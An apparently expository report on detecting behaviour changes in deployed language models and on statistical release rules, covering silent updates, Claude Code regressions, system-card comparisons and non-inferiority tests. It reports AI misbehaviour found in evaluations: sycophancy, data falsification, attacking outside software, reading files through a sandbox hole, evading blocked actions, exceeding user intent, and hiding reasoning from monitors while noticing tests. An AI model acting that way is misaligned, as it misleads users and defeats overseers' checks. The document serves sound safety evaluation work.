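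Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 with different names and found that the share of its code that was runnable fell from 52% to 10%. This fall has been wrongly cited as a change that happened without a new version.

Silent faults do occur, though. Chishti and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the API. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests. Such a fault is hard to detect from outside because most answers are fine. If the misrouted requests scored 10 points lower, for example, the average would fall by only 1.6 points.

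Intermediaries are another possible cause of observed changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o as a grader while an AI agent learned which strategies to use, and measured how much habits learned on one kind of task affected the agent's choices on another. In May 2026 the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June it was exactly zero in all eight, under the same dated model name, and Liu concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. But a rerun on June 27 found a strong effect again, so OpenAI would have had to reverse any such update within weeks.

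The exact zeros are also suspicious. The learning process involved random choices, so separate rounds should produce at least slightly different results. Identical results in every run look more like failed requests that left the agent's behavior unchanged. Liu accessed GPT-4o through the same intermediary in May and June, then used a different one for the rerun. A fault at the first intermediary, or in Liu's own software, would explain the results at least as well as an update by OpenAI.

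A more careful approach is to resend the same prompts to see how much the answers normally vary. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) did this with questions about moral dilemmas.

| Model | Time between runs | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 weeks | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 weeks | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 2 weeks | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 3 days | 82.5% |

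GPT-5.6 Luna's answers agreed slightly more after two weeks than after three days. Steady change in the model should have made them agree less, so most of the differences are probably ordinary randomness. Luna's average position on the dilemmas moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. An observer who saw 15% of its answers change, without knowing how often they normally change, could easily have reported an update. Elsewhere in the study, Huang reports a shift in behavior under an unchanged model name, so a stable name does not rule out a real change.

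### The Claude Code complaints

Sometimes the provider investigates complaints and publishes what it finds. Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude in spring 2026 to three changes in its programming tool, Claude Code, and related products. The model's parameters stayed the same, but each change altered the model's settings and so created a new version.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Test that could have revealed the problem |
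|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | A trial of whether users preferred faster answers to better ones |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Resuming sessions after an hour's pause, with unrelated experiments switched off |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | A wider set of coding tests, with and without the instruction |

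Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the tool initially reproduced the problems.

Each change reached users for a different reason. For the first, Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which the company judged a good trade. Users disagreed. More test items would have measured the loss more precisely, but they could not have shown how much users would mind it.

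The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. A test that runs each task without a long pause would never trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the tool displays reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the builds meant for customers. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public release.

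The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in the final answer. It passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop. A single drop among many tests could be due to chance, but this one appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes that less likely. A single run of that test might still have missed the drop. If scores vary between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues typically found for programming agents, detecting a 3-point drop with 80% probability takes about four runs of each version.

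The API was unaffected, so monitoring it would not have revealed any of the three problems. A customer could have detected them only by testing Claude Code itself, and the second bug only after leaving a session idle.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed OpenAI's checks, which included evidence from real users, because users' approval was a poor guide to whether the model was too eager to please.

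The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes they together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use with those of people using the old one. A model can do well on all of these measures by flattering people, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's other tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and dangerous requests, and the results generally looked good.

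Some expert testers had doubts about the update, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. It already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its pre-release checks did not yet include their work.

A test for sycophancy would have needed to measure it separately from user approval. For example, an evaluator could give both versions the same bad business plan, presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. Sycophancy has increased if the new version favors the user's plan by a wider margin than the old version does. Some of these tests should use long conversations and the memory feature, because OpenAI found that memory made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. Kirgis and colleagues later tested ChatGPT-5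 on the website and found fewer sycophantic behaviors than in GPT-4o, but still nearly one per turn.

### Changes that nobody reports

The Claude Code and GPT-4o problems became public because many users noticed them. Users readily notice a chatbot that flatters them or a programming tool that loses track of its task. They are unlikely to notice that a model has become slightly more likely to help with a rare, dangerous request, and the few people who make such requests have no reason to complain. Published cases therefore reveal some gaps in developers' tests, but nobody can use them to estimate how many changes go undetected.

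Chen and colleagues note that ChatLog, an early project that tracked ChatGPT over time, reported mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common tests. Without the minimum detectable difference, a reader cannot tell whether the model was stable or the test was too noisy to show a change. Kaplan reviewed five studies that tracked behavior from outside the model, including ChatLog and the work of Chen and Kirgis, and found that none stated how small a change it could detect.

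Causes are even harder for outsiders to identify. Anthropic could remove one line of its instructions at a time and rerun its tests, but a customer who sees only the answers can't undo the provider's changes one by one, and often can't go back to the old version at all. A customer who saved the old version's answers, with the date and settings, at least has something to compare with the new ones. If the customer also ran each prompt several times before the change, those runs show how much the answers varied when nothing was known to have changed.

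## From a score difference to a release decision

Most users haven't seen a new version when its developer decides whether to release it, so the decision rests largely on comparisons with older versions. Developers publish many of these comparisons in system cards or model cards, which are reports on how they tested a model. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each published one in August or September 2026, and the three differ widely in how much a reader can check.

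### How three developers report a comparison

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists five automated safety results, each only as a difference from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Unsafe text answers rose by 1.17 percentage points and unjustified refusals by 0.84, while unsafe answers on a multilingual test fell by 0.48. Google DeepMind concludes that the two versions perform similarly. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is right without uncertainty intervals, the number of prompts and the actual rates. The 1.17-point rise would more than double the number of unsafe answers if the earlier rate was 1%, but would hardly matter if it was 20%.

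Google DeepMind also had people read flagged answers, and reports that the losses were overwhelmingly either grading errors or not egregious. That is good practice, but the old version's score presumably includes grading errors too. In a fairer check, reviewers would read flagged answers from both versions without knowing which version wrote them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gives a ± figure with most safety scores. When the model received harmful requests through the API with no standing instructions, 94.67% (±0.73) of its answers were harmless, compared with 96.34% (±0.16) for Opus 5, the previous release. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, whether the ± figures are 95% margins or single standard errors.

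Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then add practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. The grading was deliberately strict about such detail. The rate was 99.53% with the standing instructions from Anthropic's website, and the company released the model.

Anthropic's reading of a smaller test is less convincing. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model responded appropriately 60% (±14) of the time, compared with 54% (±14) for Mythos 5. Anthropic calls these results comparable. If those are 95% margins, the true change could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 26.

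OpenAI ran a paired comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its programming agent. Both models continued each task from the same point. An AI monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations as seriously misaligned and 34 of Astra's, a reduction of 53% (95% interval about 30% to 69%). Even if no task drew a flag for both models, chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 1,000 times.

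Astra's reasoning mentioned a test more often than Sol's did (9.6% against 2.8%), so OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model mentioned one. The reduction was then 57%. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, where Astra puts less incriminating information, so some of the reduction may reflect what the monitor could detect. Elsewhere OpenAI dismisses several declines as not statistically significant, including Astra's on hateful images, but does not say how large a decline those tests could have detected.

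| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | None | ± figures on most safety rates | 95% intervals on fixed jailbreak tests |
| Runs or items | Not given | Eight runs per model on one attack test | Given for some tests |
| Paired results | Net differences only | A separate rate for each model | Same tasks, but only totals for each model |
| After a change of test | Warns readers not to compare cards | Retests older models | Retests older models and warns readers not to compare cards |
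| Largest acceptable fall in safety | Mentions child-safety thresholds without giving them | No figure for harmless answers | Mentions a "safety bar" without giving it |

Retesting older models is important because scores can change when the test does. When OpenAI updated its alignment tests in September, Sol's rate of trying to get around a blocked action rose from 5% to 7.3%, although the model had not changed. Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grader in a test of resistance to automated attacks, then reran three older models alongside the new one. It also acknowledges where it has no fair comparison. For example, Fable 5.1 once read files outside its test environment through a security hole that was closed before Opus 5 took the test.

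Outside evaluators face similar problems with less time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final checkpoint of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples, and Apollo does not consider its low falsification rate substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo could not read Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model, GPT-5.5.

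The UK AI Security Institute wrote a new test of whether Astra would attack outside software projects during a cybersecurity exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access. The result reveals a danger, but OpenAI's summary gives no rate for Sol, so it is unclear whether the update made that danger worse.

### What to settle before the results arrive

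A developer who sees the results before setting a release rule can usually find a reason to accept a decline, such as that the grader was strict, the test was small, or the standing instructions will fix the problem. Any of these may be true, but a rule written in advance makes it harder to accept them only when they are convenient.

The rule has to specify which quantity to compare and under which settings. Fable 5.1 was 1.7 points worse than Opus 5 under the API conditions but 1.0 point better with the website's instructions. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Stating that choice helps, but customers who use other settings also need results for those settings.

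The quantity judged can also be an absolute level instead of a change. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, but that the rates remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Judging the level makes sense when the old version was safer than it needed to be. But this approach doesn't flag a steady decline until the level becomes unacceptable.

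The largest acceptable fall in a safety score should depend on the harm it would allow, not on what the test can detect. If a service answers 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 resembles the prompts in the safety test, a fall of 3 percentage points means 30 more unsafe answers a day. How many are tolerable depends on what they contain, so the margin for swearing could be much wider than the margin for instructions on making a weapon.

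A margin in points also becomes too loose near the top of the scale. A 3-point fall from 96% raises the share of unsafe answers from 4% to 7%, but the same fall from 99.5% raises it sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.5%. A ratio works better for rare failures, but it needs a lot of data. If Sol and Astra had each received 73 flags, the 95% interval for the ratio between their rates would have run from 0.72 to 1.38, so even 54,218 tasks would have been too few to show that Astra's rate was at most 1.25 times Sol's.

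The rule should also guard against the worse error, which for a dangerous capability is missing a rise. The developer should therefore have to show that the score is still below the limit. Google DeepMind allows for error by setting an alert threshold below each critical level. In cybersecurity, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

Finally, the rule has to cover unclear results. A variant of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a developer could raise them against almost any unwelcome score. The rule could require the developer to run a better test within a fixed time, or to treat the threshold as crossed until there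 is one.

Chishti and colleagues propose that companies using a model write such rules themselves, with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. Their example requires a pass rate above 95% for database code and no security violations. They chose these thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them for a model whose answers vary. Even a version with a true pass rate of 96% would fail the 95% rule on 37% of 100-item tests. The zero-violation rule gets harder to pass as the test grows. A version that commits a violation in one of every 1,000 answers on average would fail a 500-answer test 39% of the time.

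### Who has to prove what

Many developers in effect release a version unless a test shows a significant decline. This rewards small tests, which rarely find anything significant. Under a non-inferiority rule, the developer must instead show that any decline is within the margin. The table compares the two rules for the safety test, with a 3-point margin and 6.6% of answers changing between versions.

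| Prompts | Version 3 points worse: released under "no significant decline" | Version 3 points worse: released under non-inferiority | Equally safe version: released under non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 5% | 32% |
| 500 | 25% | 5% | 83% |
| 2,000 | Under 1% | 5% | Over 99% |

The main argument for the non-inferiority rule is that it gives a developer who wants to release a good model a reason to build a better test.

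The objection to this rule is that good tests take time and money. With 100 prompts, the rule would hold back two-thirds of the versions that are as safe as the old one. To give such a version an 80% chance of passing, a test needs about 450 prompts if the margin is 3 points and about 4,100 if it is 1 point. Delay can also do harm, for instance when the new version fixes a security problem. The objection is a strong reason not to apply the rule to every score, but it is much weaker for a few serious risks, because a developer can prepare a large test for those long before the model is ready.

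### Forty tests at once

Suppose a developer runs 40 independent tests on a version that has not changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the average number is two. Real tests overlap, which lowers the 87% somewhat, but OpenAI is right not to treat every small decline as real.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each result then has to differ by 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but a real decline that a single test would detect 80% of the time is now detected only 33% of the time.

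The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. Suppose the five smallest p-values (the chance of a result at least that extreme if nothing has changed) are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006. Bonferroni's correction flags the first two, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags all five.

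Flagging results at the ordinary 5% level and repeating only those tests with new prompts is often better than using Bonferroni's correction. If a decline counts only when both rounds show a significant change in the same direction, the chance of any false alarm is again about 5%. The chance of detecting the real decline is 64%, almost twice as high as with the correction, and the developer typically has to repeat only a few tests.

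Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If an equally safe version has an 80% chance of passing each of 40 independent tests, it will pass all of them about once in 7,500 attempts. To give it a 90% chance of passing them all, the developer would need about 1,440 prompts per test instead of 450. This is another reason to apply the rule to a few key measures and use the other tests as warnings.

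### Choosing among checkpoints

The highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck. Choosing by score still helps if the checkpoints really differ, but less than it seems to. Suppose their true safety varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints will typically score 2.1 points above the average checkpoint but be only 0.4 points safer.

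Repeated attempts at the release test cause a similar problem. A checkpoint that is exactly 3 points worse has a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. If a developer submits ten such checkpoints, each on new prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance.

### Small losses that add up

A release rule with a 3-point margin allows a version that is 2 points less safe than its predecessor. If five releases in a row each lose 2 points, every one meets the rule, but a safety score of 96% falls to 86% and unsafe answers rise from 4% to 14%.

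Something similar can happen over just two releases. On the harmful requests without standing instructions, Fable 5 scored 96.94%, Opus 5 scored 96.34% and Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%. Fable 5.1 is therefore 1.7 points below Opus 5 but 2.3 points below Fable 5. A new model can also seem like a bigger improvement than it is if its predecessor was unusually bad. Since GPT-5.6 overstepped users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, some of Astra's improvement over Sol may only reverse that decline.

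Readers can seldom add up the changes themselves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* warns, as the card for 3.7 Flash does, that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of its alignment report against internal discussions, and the check turned up a borderline audit result that the draft left out. Anthropic replied that the result was within noise. That is a fair reason not to draw a conclusion from a single result, but several falls that are each within noise can add up to a fall larger than noise would explain.

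To keep small losses from adding up across releases, the developer should compare every new version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor, and set a limit on the total loss. The developer has to keep the baseline model usable, or at least save its answers so that a new grader can score them. If the test changes, the developer has to run the baseline on the new test or use items shared by both tests to link their scores. When models improve, the developer should move the baseline up, or the rule will allow a return to the old level. The new baseline should be a version that has been retested, because the highest recorded score was probably a lucky one.

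### One decision from first run to verdict

In the invented safety test, the developer writes down its release rule before testing. On 500 hidden prompts, with ten answers to each from every version, the new version must be no more than 3 points less safe than its predecessor and no more than 4 points less safe than a baseline from two releases ago. The whole 95% interval for each difference must lie within its limit. The developer may try twice. Each attempt has at most a 2.5% risk of passing a version that is less safe by the full 3 or 4 points, so the total risk is at most 5%. The developer also stops the release if staff find a kind of request on which safety has fallen by more than 10 points and new prompts confirm the drop.

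The developer first tests the new version on the 500 prompts. Safe answers fall from 480 to 473, with 20 answers turning unsafe and 13 turning safe, which could easily be chance. The developer then reruns the old version, alternating it with the new one over several days, as Anthropic advises for public coding tests. The old version gives 479 safe answers this time, so there is no sign that the test conditions have shifted. Its two runs differ on 25 prompts, so ordinary randomness can account for most of the 33 changed answers.

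With ten answers per prompt from each version, the paired comparison still shows a fall of 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to −0.1. The new version seems slightly less safe, but the fall is within the margin. If the rule had specified these prompts, the developer could have gone on to the baseline comparison.

On the hidden prompts, the score fell by 2.2 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5. The interval includes the 3-point limit, so the version has not passed. The falls on the old and hidden prompts differ by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so there is no clear evidence that familiarity with the old prompts helped the new version.

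Staff now look at individual answers and pick out the hidden prompts that the old version answered safely at least nine times out of ten and the new version at most three. For a prompt whose true rate has not changed, the chance of such a drop is at most 1 in 400, so luck should produce no more than one or two cases. They find 14, which account for nearly all of the fall. Eleven of them present a dangerous request as a scene in a novel, and the answers contain instructions that would work, so the drop is not a grading error.

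The hidden form has 40 such fictional requests. Safety fell by about 21 points on those and by 0.6 on the other 460. Staff singled out this group because it looked bad, so the 21 points may be an overestimate. They write 100 new fictional requests and find that safety fell by 18 points on them, with an interval from 12 to 24. This exceeds the 10-point limit, so the developer stops the release.

The developer trains the model further on fictional requests and makes a second attempt. Because the old hidden prompts guided the repair, the developer tests the repaired version on 500 new ones. This version is 0.3 points less safe than its predecessor, with an interval from −1.6 to +1.0, and 1.9 points less safe than the baseline, with an interval from −3.4 to −0.4. Both intervals are within their limits, so the developer releases the repaired version. The next version will start with almost half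 of the 4-point allowance already used.
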